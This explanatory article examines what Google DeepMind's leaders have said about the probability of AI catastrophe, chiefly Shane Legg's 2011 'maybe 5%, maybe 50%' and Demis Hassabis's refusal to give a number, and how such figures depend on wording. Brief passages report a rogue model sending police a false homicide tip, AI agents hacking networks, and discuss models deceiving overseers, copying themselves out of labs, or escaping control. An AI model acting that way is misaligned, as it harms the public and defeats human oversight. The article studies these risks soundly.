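# Google DeepMind leaders on the probability of AI catastrophe

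## Who was asked, and what a probability of AI catastrophe means

Google DeepMind is the main artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its leaders have spoken publicly since 2011 about the chance that AI will destroy humanity. That year, co-founder Shane Legg answered a question about human extinction with "maybe 5%, maybe 50%". Co-founder Demis Hassabis calls the risk "non-zero" and probably "non-negligible", but will not put a number on it. In a 2025 safety paper, researchers at the company treat severe harm from highly capable AI as possible but give no probability.

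Treating these as rival estimates of one quantity would be a mistake, partly because the speakers held very different positions when they spoke, and partly because "the probability of AI catastrophe" can refer to many quantities.

### The company and its leaders

Legg met Hassabis in 2009 at University College London, where Legg was a postdoctoral researcher. In 2010 they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. According to a 2023 profile of Legg in TIME, they wanted to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the full range of human mental work, and then use it to solve humanity's problems. From the start, then, the founders were trying to build the technology whose dangers interviewers now ask them about. DeepMind was about a year old when Legg gave the 2011 answer.

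Google bought the start-up in 2014. Patel explains in *Inside Google's big AI shuffle* that Google ran DeepMind as a separate company inside Alphabet while keeping its own AI team, Google Brain. In April 2023 Google merged the two into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. The 2025 paper therefore comes from a division of one of the world's largest companies, and that company sells the kind of system the paper is about.

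Legg was DeepMind's chief scientist from its founding and became chief AGI scientist at the merger. In 2023 he also led the team working on the technical safety of AGI. He raised the risk of AI catastrophe with job applicants to see how they reacted, and told TIME that many of them found such talk "completely bonkers".

Lila Ibrahim, then the company's chief operating officer, told the magazine that conversations with Legg had made her worry about her children's future. DeepMind (2018) announced her as its first chief operating officer in April 2018, after a career at Intel, the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins and the online-course company Coursera. She interviewed for more than 50 hours for the job, according to Fortune (2026), and in 2026 she became chief AI readiness officer, a new post for her. Her answer on extinction resembles Hassabis's. "It's not zero," she told Royle (2026),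 adding that anything beyond that would be guessing.

Hassabis is no longer chief executive of Google DeepMind. He and Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and Alphabet, announced the change in two messages to staff, which Google published on August 5, 2026 as *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. He told staff that he was handing over his "day-to-day operational responsibilities" to have more time for the larger questions around AGI, which he felt was "close at hand".

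Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, now runs it as a senior vice president. He oversees the development of Gemini, Google's family of AI models, along with frontier research and the Gemini app. Nolan (2026) notes in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai and does not hold a stand-alone chief executive title, so news reports that call him the "chief" of Google DeepMind are describing his job rather than his title. As background to the reshuffle, Nolan also reports that the next flagship model was months late and that several senior researchers had left. Neither Pichai nor Hassabis presented the move as a dispute over safety.

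The change affects how much we can learn about the company from a statement by Hassabis. Until August 2026, he decided what the laboratory built and when. He now advises the people who decide. None of the three statements at the head of this section is Kavukcuoglu's. *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, reports on an interview with him in late November, in which he credited recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help to build better AI systems, with speeding up the laboratory's releases. He also acknowledged the danger without estimating its size, saying that Google would never give up human oversight entirely, for fear of losing control of a superintelligence.

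In September 2026, Hassabis and Legg launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI, with James Manyika, a senior Google executive, as the third director. Curi (2026) reports in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* that Legg is its managing editor. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the institute's warning that its essays "should not be read as Google's official view". The same caution applies to interviews, where Legg's range and Hassabis's adjectives are personal judgements and should not be read as figures the company has adopted.

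### The basic terms

AGI here means AI that matches humans at most or all cognitive tasks. Definitions differ slightly, even within the company. TIME's profile of Legg describes an AI that can do "practically any" cognitive task a human can. In their launch essay for the institute, Legg, Hassabis and Manyika define it more strictly, as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. By that definition, a machine that outdoes professors at mathematics but still fails at something simple is not AGI. Constantin reports that the three directors think present systems fall short in this way, failing at some basic tasks, and expect the gaps to close soon. Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to declare AGI achieved. "Human-level AI", the phrase used in the 2011 interview, means roughly the same as AGI.

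Superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, is AI far more capable than any human across most fields. On DeepMind's proposed scale of AI performance, which the blog Zbigatron reproduces, a "competent" system is at least as good as the median skilled adult, and a "superhuman" one outperforms every human. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately. Stockfish, a chess program, is superhuman but narrow, because it beats everybody at chess and can do nothing else. Only a system that is both superhuman and general counts as artificial superintelligence. The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters for risk because a person may think AGI itself is fairly safe but worry about what it would go on to build. In their launch essay, the institute's directors list a possible "loss of control in future self-improving systems" among their concerns.

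Extinction is the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, such as a world in which people survive but have permanently lost any say over what happens to them. An existential catastrophe is therefore at least as likely as extinction, and may be much more likely. The 2025 paper's term "severe harm" is broader still, because it includes disasters from which humanity could recover.

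P(doom), where "p" stands for probability, is an informal term for how likely a person thinks it is that AI leads to extinction or a comparable disaster. "Doom" has no agreed definition, so two people can compare their figures and learn very little about whether they agree.

### Four things to settle before giving a number

A figure for the risk from AI is a degree of belief, because there is no record of earlier civilisations that built AGI from which to calculate a frequency. The exact wording of the question therefore matters more, since no data set shows what the speaker was measuring. To interpret a figure, a reader needs to know what event it refers to, what it is conditional on, what period it covers, and what the speaker assumes about future safety work.

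Royle compares two well-known estimates that may not refer to the same event. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, puts the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10% to 20%. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly". Royle says in passing that Amodei means our existence, but the quoted words could also describe a lasting tyranny or a ruinous war, so readers can't tell from the figures which man is more worried about extinction. Hassabis's position is similarly unclear. The headline of a French report on the institute's launch, *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind, un groupe de réflexion* (2026), attributes to him a "non-zero probability of disaster" (in translation), and "disaster" could mean many things.

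**The condition.** Some people answer the question "will AI destroy humanity?" and others answer "will AI destroy humanity if someone builds AGI?" The answer to the second is a conditional probability: the chance of one event on the assumption that another happens. If only AGI could do the damage, the two are related by a simple product:

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe, given AGI)

Someone who thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving, and a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does, should answer 10% when asked for the overall probability of catastrophe from AGI and 20% when asked for the probability if AGI arrives. The two answers get closer as AGI seems more certain, so they are nearly the same for someone who now believes, as Hassabis does, that AGI is close. In 2011, when most researchers dismissed such forecasts, the two answers could differ widely.

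Estimates also differ in the period they cover. Hinton gives three decades and Amodei gives no limit. The period matters because risk accumulates. A constant risk of 0.5% a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, adds up to about 5% over ten years, 14% over thirty and 39% over a century, so someone could quote any of these three figures while holding the same belief. The period can also start from an event, as in "within ten years of the first AGI", which lets the speaker give a probability without estimating when AGI will arrive.

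**Further safety work.** A forecaster counts the precautions that people will probably take, but someone giving a warning may leave them out on purpose to show what happens if nobody acts. Ibrahim was giving Royle a warning of this kind when she said that doing nothing to mitigate the risks would lead "exactly where we don't want to go". In 2023, Legg told TIME that he saw a 70% chance that by 2028 he and others would have solved the problem of making powerful AI behave as its creators intend. Someone that confident in the research should give a much lower probability of catastrophe when counting on its success than when supposing that it stops tomorrow.

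A hypothetical example shows how these choices can change an honest answer. Maria, a researcher with settled opinions, thinks there is an 80% chance that somebody builds AGI by 2050. If that happens and safety work continues as she expects, she thinks there is a 10% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100. She believes half of this risk is extinction and the rest is ruin with survivors, and that half of the extinction risk falls before 2050. She expects the safety work to prevent two thirds of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen. Three journalists call to ask her about the risk.

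| | First journalist | Second journalist | Third journalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | Extinction | Existential catastrophe | Existential catastrophe |
| Condition | None | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2050 |
| Time window | By 2050 | By 2100 | By 2100 |
| Safety work | Continues as expected | Continues as expected | Stops today |
| Maria's answer | 2% | 10% | 30% |

The second answer, 10%, is one of her opinions, and she derives the other two from it. For the first, she halves the 10% because the journalist asked only about extinction, halves it again because he asked only about the years to 2050, and takes 80% of the result because AGI may not arrive by then, which leaves 2%. She assumes that nothing short of AGI could kill everyone. For the third, she assumes no safety work, which triples the 10% to 30%.

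Her highest answer is fifteen times her lowest, although she has not changed her mind. If the journalists print only the percentages, their readers will think the answers came from three different people, one fairly relaxed, one concerned and one alarmed.

Readers can just as easily make the opposite error and see agreement where there is none. Suppose the first journalist puts the same question to Maria's colleague Tom, who also says 10%. He seems to agree with Maria because she gave the second journalist the same figure. But his estimate is five times the one she gave when the first journalist asked her the same question.

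## Shane Legg's 2011 answer: "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%"

Legg gave these figures by email to Alexander Kruel, who published the interview on the community blog LessWrong on 17 June 2011. Kruel, who posted there as XiXiDu, was writing to AI researchers to learn how academics saw the risks of advanced AI, and told them he was neither a journalist nor attached to a university. He introduced Legg as a computer scientist working on theoretical models of superintelligent machines and did not mention DeepMind. The answer was therefore first presented as an academic's, though people who quote it now usually present it as a Google executive's view.

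Kruel asked for two probabilities given "badly done AI", one for "negative" consequences and one for "extremely negative" consequences. He explained in a note that "negative" meant human extinction and "extremely negative" meant human suffering, so he ranked suffering as worse than extinction. He set no time limit and did not define "badly done".

Legg replied that it "depends a lot on how you define things". He thought humanity would probably go extinct eventually and technology would likely play a part. But he saw a big difference between extinction within a million years and extinction "within a year of something like human level AI". He gave figures only for the one-year case: "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." He added, "I don't think anybody has a good estimate of this."

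The figures therefore cover only the first year after an event whose date Legg did not know. He gave no number for later years.

It is less clear whether Legg kept Kruel's condition that the AI be badly done. If his figure was only for badly done AI, his figure for human-level AI in general would have been lower. His sentence mentions only the arrival of human-level AI, so either reading is possible.

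Legg named two possible values and did not rule out 2% or 70%, although people often write his answer as the interval "5–50%". His two values put humanity's chance of surviving the year at 95% or 50%. By giving values so far apart, he was mostly reporting how little he knew, but he evidently did not regard the risk as remote.

### His other answers to Kruel

Legg was much more definite about when human-level AI would arrive. He gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no wars or disasters and favourable political and economic conditions.

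Kruel also asked how likely a human-level machine with a fast internet connection was to modify itself into a massively superhuman one within hours, days or five years. Legg declined to give probabilities. He called "human level" a vague term, because a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. He suspected that the first big step beyond human level would come from the team that understood the system and scaled it up, and that the machine would probably improve itself after that. He could not tell how fast this would go. It "could be very fast, could be impossible", because even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from each addition of computing power.

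This uncertainty may explain much of the gap between 5% and 50%, though Legg did not make the connection himself. For people to die out within a year of human-level AI, something has to happen quickly, most obviously a rapid advance to superintelligence. Someone unsure whether that advance would be very fast or impossible has good reason to hesitate between a low figure and a high one.

Legg thought prolonged suffering, the second half of Kruel's question, was "quite unlikely". He expected that if a superintelligent machine decided to get rid of humanity, it would do so efficiently, and he did not think people would deliberately build machines to maximise suffering. He did not discuss whether a machine might cause suffering as a by-product of some other goal.

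In a comment under the interview, one reader argued that even extinction was unlikely. The reader thought a superintelligence would value history and would keep some humans to learn from, because humans had set off a major transition in evolution. Another reader replied that an AI might keep the information about humans without keeping the humans. Legg's estimate depends heavily on what a machine would want, but he gave Kruel no argument on that subject.

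Legg saw "a bit of a chicken and egg issue" in working out how to make AI provably safe before trying to build AGI. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone on how a human-level AI would work, and he did not see how anyone could make a thing safe without knowing what it was. He thought some theoretical questions were worth studying early, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" until people had a concrete understanding of AGI. A reader replied that one can understand a space of designs, and check which of them are safe, without building any of them. That is a fair point about the order of work, but it assumes that somebody can describe the designs in enough detail to check them, which Legg doubted.

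He nevertheless called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. Kruel had asked him to rank the risks assuming nobody did anything to reduce them.

Legg thought that work on AI risk needed much more money, but that money alone would help little and might make matters worse. He saw culture as the larger obstacle, and expected the study of AGI's risks to "remain fringe" until people took seriously the idea of AGI within their lifetimes. But he thought this change in attitude could also be dangerous, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies and governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. Legg had already co-founded DeepMind, which would be a competitor in any such race.

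### The argument before the number

Legg had already raised this worry before the interview, at the end of the doctoral thesis he completed in 2008. He argued that humans dominate the earth through intelligence rather than strength or speed, and that the consequences of losing their lead in intelligence were hard to imagine. Once someone credibly demonstrated general intelligence in a machine, he expected a much larger and more powerful machine to follow shortly. He then turned to the statistician I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines that are better than people at design go on to design even better machines.

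Legg gave no probability of disaster in the thesis, and his argument did not require one. He argued that it was prudent to prepare if the effects would be profound and there was "at least a small probability" of such machines in the foreseeable future. He wrote that moral and social thinking had always lagged behind technology, and that people who waited until the machines looked likely would be too late to think the matter through. He also wrote that the machines could instead bring an age of unprecedented prosperity.

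In the thesis he singled out the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, as perhaps the leading organisation working on the problem. By 2009 he was criticising its strategy. The LessWrong post *2009 Shane Legg funding safe AGI* reproduces a passage where he says the institute seemed to trust only a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. Legg thought that relying on one effort "spells almost certain failure". He proposed a parent organisation that, like a venture capital firm, would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. General safety ideas would develop in the background. Once a team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

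The plan fits Legg's later chicken-and-egg remark, since the detailed safety work waits until there is a design to work on. It also needs a parent organization with authority over whichever team takes the lead, and enough time between "serious progress" and a dangerous machine, neither of which he could guarantee.

He gave reasons to doubt both in a talk on 31 October 2009. The Lecture List advertised it as a two-hour event at Birkbeck College in London. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, reported two days later that about 50 people had attended the meeting, which the transhumanist group UKH+ organised. Legg's final slide, the last of 43, set out what he called the Halloween Scenario. Its steps were these:

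1. By the early 2020s, desktop computers that perform a petaflop, or a million billion calculations a second, are widely available.
2. AI researchers have powerful algorithms that explain and reproduce what "deep belief networks" do. These were an early kind of many-layered neural network.
3. Scientists understand fairly well how the brain does reinforcement learning, which means learning from reward.
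4. Many research groups are therefore working on AGI designs modelled on the brain.
5. Some of these groups get promising results and gain access to the supercomputers of the day, which run at an exaflop, a thousand times faster than the desktop machines.
6. Nobody has a practical theory of "Friendly AI", the name then in use for AI that stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes.

Wood thought only the first assumption was uncontentious, and Legg spent most of the talk defending the other two. On algorithms, he pointed to MC-AIXI, a program that workably approximated AIXI, his doctoral supervisor Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal learning agent. Nobody had programmed MC-AIXI to play any particular game well, yet it had learned noughts and crosses, rock-paper-scissors and a simple version of Pac-Man, and it was starting on draughts. On the brain, Legg cited experiments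 on genetically modified mice in which researchers could switch parts of the reward system on and off. He had asked several people in that field whether they would understand the system before 2020, and they typically said they should understand it well before then.

The scenario is frightening because of the jump in the fifth step. In Wood's account, a group develops an algorithm that is almost at human level on a petaflop machine, then runs it on hardware a thousand times as fast. Superintelligence might then appear suddenly, with unpredictable results. Each group does what any successful research group would do when offered a better computer, without recklessness or malice.

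However, the scenario is incomplete as an argument for extinction. It gives reasons to expect powerful AI before a theory of safe AI, but doesn't explain why an AI built without such a theory would kill everyone, or how likely that would be. Someone could therefore accept all six steps and still answer either 5% or 50%. The scenario also assumes that the algorithm can turn a thousandfold increase in computing power into a large gain in intelligence. By 2011 Legg was telling Kruel that returns might diminish sharply.

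Wood considered two responses. The first was for researchers to switch from AGI in general to Friendly AI, but he thought this would be very hard to arrange because groups in many countries worked independently. The second was to look for reasons to believe that AGI would take longer, which he called reckless given the progress. Dirk Bruere, a commenter on Wood's post, suggested that people could probably create Friendly AI only after they understood AGI, and so "possibly too late". Legg later made the same point to Kruel.

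Legg had already forecast human-level AI in a blog post, which Al Fin (2009) summarised in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*. He expected it around 2025 to 2028, with a 90% confidence interval from 2018 to 2036. If that interval left 5% on each side, he was then 95% sure of human-level AI by 2036. In the interview with Kruel, he gave only a 90% chance by 2050. So he had become more open to a long delay, although he described his prediction at the end of 2011 as unchanged.

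### What other researchers told Kruel

Legg's answer was very different from most of the others Kruel received. According to *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series*, Kruel published interviews from 2011 to 2013. *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that collects AI forecasts, counts 37 experts. Twenty of them gave complete figures for the arrival of human-level AI, with median dates of 2025 for a 10% chance, 2035 for 50% and 2070 for 90%. Legg's dates were seven, seven and twenty years earlier, which is optimistic about progress but not extreme.

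Views on extinction varied widely, though most respondents seem to have found the idea implausible. In a selection of replies that AI Impacts describes as arbitrary, Brandon Rohrer said less than 1%, Tim Finin 0.001 (0.1%) and Peter Gacs near 1%. Pat Hayes said "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Pei Wang did not think it made much sense to speak of probability. At the other extreme, Michael Dyer treated the loss of human dominance as certain and thought survival would depend on whether "our robot masters" chose to keep some people around.

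Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, answered 0.01% for the current century in XiXiDu's *Q&A with experts on risks from AI 2*. Legg's 5% and 50% are 500 and 5,000 times as high, even though his estimate covered one year and Nilsson's covered most of a century. Michael Littman, then head of computer science at Rutgers University, answered "epsilon", the mathematical symbol for an arbitrarily small quantity.

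| | Legg | Nilsson | Littman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of human-level AI by | 2028 | 2050 | 2062 |
| Human-level AI becomes vastly superhuman within five years | "We just don't know" | 90% | 1% |
| Human extinction from badly done AI | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" (within a year of human-level AI) | 0.01% (this century) | "epsilon" |

Littman doubted that a machine could "turbocharge" its intelligence by introspection, because intelligence depends on trying things in the world and seeing what works, and the speed of events in the world limits how quickly that can happen. A rapid climb to superintelligence would be the most obvious cause of a catastrophe within a year, so a catastrophe that soon is less likely without one.

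Nilsson thought the rapid climb very likely but put extinction at one in ten thousand, a combination that several LessWrong readers found odd. One of them noted that Nilsson had replaced Kruel's "human-level" with a different test, whether AI could do about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people, and suggested that a machine built to fill orders has no evident reason to take over the world. On this reading, Nilsson and Legg could agree about speed but disagree about the machines' goals.

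The question had also changed by the time Nilsson saw it. Kruel now defined "badly done" AI as AGI that can modify itself and that nobody has proved harmless. Nobody knew how to prove this, so the definition covered practically every self-modifying AGI. In a later version he added a time limit of 100 years. The answers are therefore not strictly comparable, but no change of wording could plausibly explain a 500-fold difference.

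The sceptical majority may deserve less weight than its size suggests, because Kruel chose whom to write to and not everyone answered. Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, was the first person he approached and never replied. Readers also complained that the questions sounded loaded. One argued that most of the researchers had apparently never encountered the main argument for the danger, which is that a capable system will tend to seek resources and protect itself whatever its final goal.

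Littman would have disagreed that academics were paying too little attention. He thought people were "hypersensitive" to the subject, because every time he demonstrated a learning robot, somebody asked whether it was the first step towards Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films. He also remarked that such surveys reveal more about researchers' mental state than about the future, which applies to his own "epsilon" as much as to Legg's 50%.

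### How people misquote the answer

The most serious distortion presents the 2011 answer as a new forecast. Improve the News' *Shane Legg*, a page that collects claims by public figures, attributes to Legg a "50% chance of AGI within 3 years", followed by a "5-50% chance of extinction ONE YEAR LATER". The page puts these words in quotation marks and dates them 22 January 2025.

Somebody probably took Legg's 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028, which was three years away in January 2025, and attached the extinction figures from the same interview. "Within a year" became "one year later", which turns a period into a date. The new version also leaves out Legg's "I don't know" and his remark that nobody has a good estimate. It looks like a confident two-step prediction from 2025, when Legg had fourteen more years of experience than when he answered Kruel.

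A widely read online table of p(doom) figures contains a milder version of the same mistake. It lists Legg at about 5–50% and dates the entry 23 May 2025, among people who did give estimates that year. According to the table's reference, an editor looked up the interview that day. The reference also dates the interview to 17 May 2011, a month too early.

Other errors concern Legg's words on related subjects. AGIRecord's *Shane Legg*, an entry in a catalogue of AI predictions, attributes the sentence "I think human level AI will be passed in the mid 2020s" to the LessWrong interview, but it does not appear there. The entry also gives 2018 as Legg's predicted date and marks the prediction as incorrect, although he saw only a 10% chance of human-level AI by that year.

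*Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction to the subject, reports that Legg has said in interviews that superintelligent AI will be "something approaching absolute power". The phrase comes from his thesis, where he qualified it in a way the FAQ omits. He wrote that if there is ever to be something approaching absolute power, a superintelligent machine would come close. He had just quoted Lord Acton's saying that power corrupts, and called it perhaps too pessimistic, since power "amplifies intention" and can serve good intentions as well as bad ones.

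### What Legg has said since

In his well-known later interviews, Legg estimates when AGI will arrive and how likely researchers are to make it safe, but he does not update his extinction figures. The closest thing to an update is the 70% chance he gave TIME in 2023 that the alignment problem would be solved by 2028. The remaining 30% is not an estimate of doom, because researchers might solve the problem after 2028 but before anyone builds a dangerous system, and a failure of alignment might not kill everyone.

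The 2023 figure suggests that Legg's outlook had changed. In 2011 he could not see how to make something safe without knowing what it was, but by 2023 he had "a feeling this is doable". He told TIME that later work had dealt with many of the difficulties early researchers foresaw, such as getting AI systems to understand human values, and that many pessimists had failed to revise their views in response.

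In *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same year, he described a method for making AI systems act ethically. He said that trying to contain a very capable system probably wouldn't work, so developers had to give it good values from the start. Legg wanted systems to work through a decision step by step instead of giving the first answer they produce, as a language model does when it responds at once. They would list the possible actions, predict what each would lead to, judge the results against ethical principles that society has chosen, and take the best action. People would check the reasoning as well as the outcome.

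Dwarkesh Patel asked Legg what would ensure that a system that understood every ethical theory followed the one its makers specified. Legg said people would have to check that it did so consistently. When Patel asked whether rewarding good behaviour might also train the system to deceive, Legg agreed that reinforcement had "some dangerous aspects", which was why he preferred to inspect the system's reasoning. The proposal is far more concrete than anything he offered Kruel, but it relies on people being able to read a machine's reasoning and trust what they read.

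Legg told Dwarkesh Patel there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, but he didn't estimate the probability of extinction, and Patel didn't ask him to. Patel asked whether DeepMind had done more for AI safety or for AI capabilities, which Legg found hard to judge. He said the company had given AI safety some credibility, but that around 2013 its first safety hire would only work on it part-time because he feared damaging his career. This matches what Legg had told Kruel about safety being a fringe subject with a cultural problem. Legg also conceded that DeepMind had accelerated capabilities, "maybe" by a little, but argued that much of the progress would have happened before long anyway.

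He returned to timing in December 2025, when the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed him for the company's podcast. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* reports that he gave even odds of "minimal AGI", a system that can do the cognitive tasks most people can do, by 2028. "Full AGI", which would also match the most exceptional human minds, would follow three to six years later. The summary of Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025) lists safety testing, ethical reasoning, lost jobs and the distribution of wealth among the subjects but doesn't mention the odds of extinction.

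Legg also co-wrote the company's 2025 safety paper and the DeepMind Institute's launch essay. None of this shows whether he would now say 5%, 50% or something else. His confidence in alignment research points to a lower figure than before, but he also believes AGI is near, and companies are now racing as he feared, which could point to a higher one. In the autumn of 2026, editors were still adding new estimates to the online table of p(doom) figures, and they still cited the interview with Kruel for Legg.

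## Demis Hassabis's refusal to give a number

Legg told Kruel that he did not know how likely extinction was, but gave two figures. Hassabis also says that he does not know, and he gives no figures. His position has changed little since early 2024. He says that the risk is above zero, that nobody can say by how much, and that people should work on it now. However, he has been asked different questions, and he has used stronger adjectives in some answers than in others.

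### Hard Fork, February 2024

Kevin Roose and Casey Newton interviewed Hassabis on 21 February 2024 for Hard Fork, their New York Times technology podcast, and published the conversation two days later. That week, Google suspended Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people after critics objected to its images of people of colour in Nazi-era uniforms. The chapter list for the episode, *Demis Hassabis on Chatbots to AGI* (2024), shows that the part headed with the p(doom) question lasts about four and a half minutes, so Hassabis gave it more than a brief reply.

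A listener paraphrased the gist of that reply in notes. Hassabis pointed out that Hinton and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, disagreed about the danger, and he took this as a sign that nobody knew. He thought it was nonsense to put a probability on the effects of such a transformative technology, but he did know that the risk was non-zero and worth careful debate and research. Even if the risk was relatively small, a term he did not define, he wanted people to prepare for it rather than wait until the eve of AGI.

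He also hoped to have a better answer in five years, which would be early 2029. He seems to have thought research might eventually supply a number, since someone who considered it meaningless in principle to give a probability for an unprecedented event would have no reason to expect a better answer later. But that answer could come after AGI has arrived. Legg had told Dwarkesh Patel the year before that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

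### The Lex Fridman interview, July 2025

Hassabis gave his fullest answer near the end of a conversation of more than two hours with the podcaster Lex Fridman. They had been discussing whether governments would start a Manhattan Project for AI. Hassabis hoped instead for something like CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where the best researchers would carefully complete the final steps to AGI together.

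Fridman then asked Hassabis for his p(doom), the probability that human civilisation destroys itself, calling it a "ridiculous question". According to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis*, Hassabis replied that he had no number because one would "imply a level of precision that is not there". He said he did not know how other people were getting their numbers, and he also found the notion a little ridiculous. He did say that the risk was "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible", which he called "pretty sobering" in itself.

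He then said he did not know what these technologies would be able to do, how fast they would take off or how controllable they would be. He thought some of the problems might be much easier than researchers had expected, as he hoped, and others might be harder than anyone had guessed.

The stakes were also huge, ranging from the end of disease and scarcity to the doom scenarios. He concluded that the only sensible course was to proceed with "cautious optimism". He described the dangers as risks "we know are there, but we can't quite quantify", and wanted researchers to use the scientific method to define them more precisely and then deal with them. He said this would probably take ten times the present effort. As on Hard Fork, he treated the uncertainty as something research could reduce.

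Fridman's question was much broader than the one Kruel asked Legg. It had no time limit, did not mention AI and did not specify extinction, so taken literally, it covers nuclear war and any collapse that leaves survivors. Hassabis answered as if it were about AI, which is how most people understand p(doom).

He also said that, given climate change, ageing and the strain on resources, he would be "really worried for humanity" if he did not know that something like AI was coming. So he sees AI both as a new danger to civilisation and as a possible remedy for old ones. Someone could think AI has a non-negligible chance of ending civilisation and still think civilisation is safer with it than without it. He did not indicate in his answer to Fridman how he would weigh the two effects.

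### The Axios summit and the statements of 2026

In December 2025, Axios co-founder Mike Allen interviewed Hassabis on stage at the news company's AI+ summit in San Francisco. Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks* reports that Hassabis put AGI five to ten years away. He expected it to need one or two more breakthroughs on the scale of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. He listed cyberattacks on energy and water systems among possible "catastrophic outcomes" and said these were "probably almost already happening now", though perhaps without very sophisticated AI.

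Axios's article does not mention p(doom), but TeamDay's *How Demis Hassabis Sees the Path to AGI*, a summary of the interview, reports that he called the risk "non-zero" and dismissed precise percentages as "nonsense because no one knows". The wording is second-hand, but it closely matches what the listener heard on Hard Fork almost two years earlier, so "nonsense" is probably Hassabis's own word. According to the summary, he also said that if the risk is non-zero, "you must put significant resources and attention on that".

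He also gave Allen a reason to think commercial pressure would help, which is that business customers want guarantees and will leave a company whose model seriously misbehaves. TeamDay doubts whether this incentive would work for AGI-level systems. The doubt is reasonable, because customers can only leave a supplier over a failure if they notice it and survive it.

Hassabis's remarks grew more urgent in 2026. In January he told a World Economic Forum audience that after AGI "we would be in uncharted territory". In a conversation that Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) published in June, he said AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster. He also worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* reports that in July he wrote of a "precious window" before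 AGI arrives.

On 14 October 2026, Hassabis, by then chair of Google DeepMind, spoke at Ireland's International AI Summit in Dublin. AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had been breaking into computer networks that year. Anthropic had also discovered that a rogue model sent the police a false tip about a homicide, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief warns AI hacks are just the beginning* (2026).

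Hassabis called the AI agent hacks "early warning shots". The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that he thought today's systems were too weak to cause major damage, but that bigger incidents could come within a year or two if security did not catch up. This is easier to test than "non-zero" because it gives a timeframe and a condition. But it concerns damage far short of the end of civilisation, and "could" leaves the odds open.

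### The reasoning behind the refusal

Taken together, his answers amount to an argument with six steps:

1. Nobody knows what advanced AI systems will be able to do, how fast they will improve or how well people will be able to control them.
2. The size of the danger depends on all three.
3. Leading experts disagree widely about the danger, which suggests that the available evidence does not settle the matter.
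4. A percentage would therefore convey knowledge that nobody has, and would mislead.
5. The same ignorance prevents anyone from ruling out a catastrophe.
6. Because so much is at stake, people should study and reduce the risk without waiting for a number.

Hassabis implies the second step without stating it, and few people would dispute it. He has given reasons for most of the other steps, though seldom when discussing p(doom).

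Hassabis told Fridman that five or ten years earlier, he would have said a machine probably had to act in the world, or at least in a simulation, to understand everyday physics, such as what happens when a glass falls off a table. Google's video generator Veo 3 then learned to depict liquids, materials and lighting convincingly from videos. Hassabis found this "pretty surprising", although he had worked in the field throughout and had once written physics engines for computer games by hand. If someone with his experience can misjudge what the next systems will learn, a forecast of what AGI will be able to do deserves even less trust.

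Hassabis was just as uncertain about how fast AI would progress when Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in February 2024, the same month as his Hard Fork interview. He said nobody knew whether making models larger would keep improving them, and that the way to find out was to test it. He agreed that AGI might speed up AI research itself, but thought this would depend on what people used the first AGI systems for. On that view, part of the uncertainty is about human choices, and laboratory work could not remove that part.

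On control, he told Dwarkesh Patel that researchers lacked good enough tests for whether a system can deceive people or copy its own code out of the laboratory. This is probably his best support for the first step, because a sound estimate would require the results of such tests. He named some ways to make progress, including secure simulations for experimenting on a system and narrow AI tools that help people analyse a more general one.

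The appeal to Hinton and LeCun is less convincing. Their disagreement shows that the evidence has not persuaded everyone, but one of them may have the better arguments, and few people are better placed to judge than Hassabis. In another interview, according to a listener's notes, he placed himself "in the middle" between famous people who see no risk and those like Hinton who see a lot, which is itself a rough estimate. Taken literally, with Hinton's 10% to 20% as the upper end, it would put Hassabis somewhere below 20%, but he was probably speaking too loosely to support that calculation.

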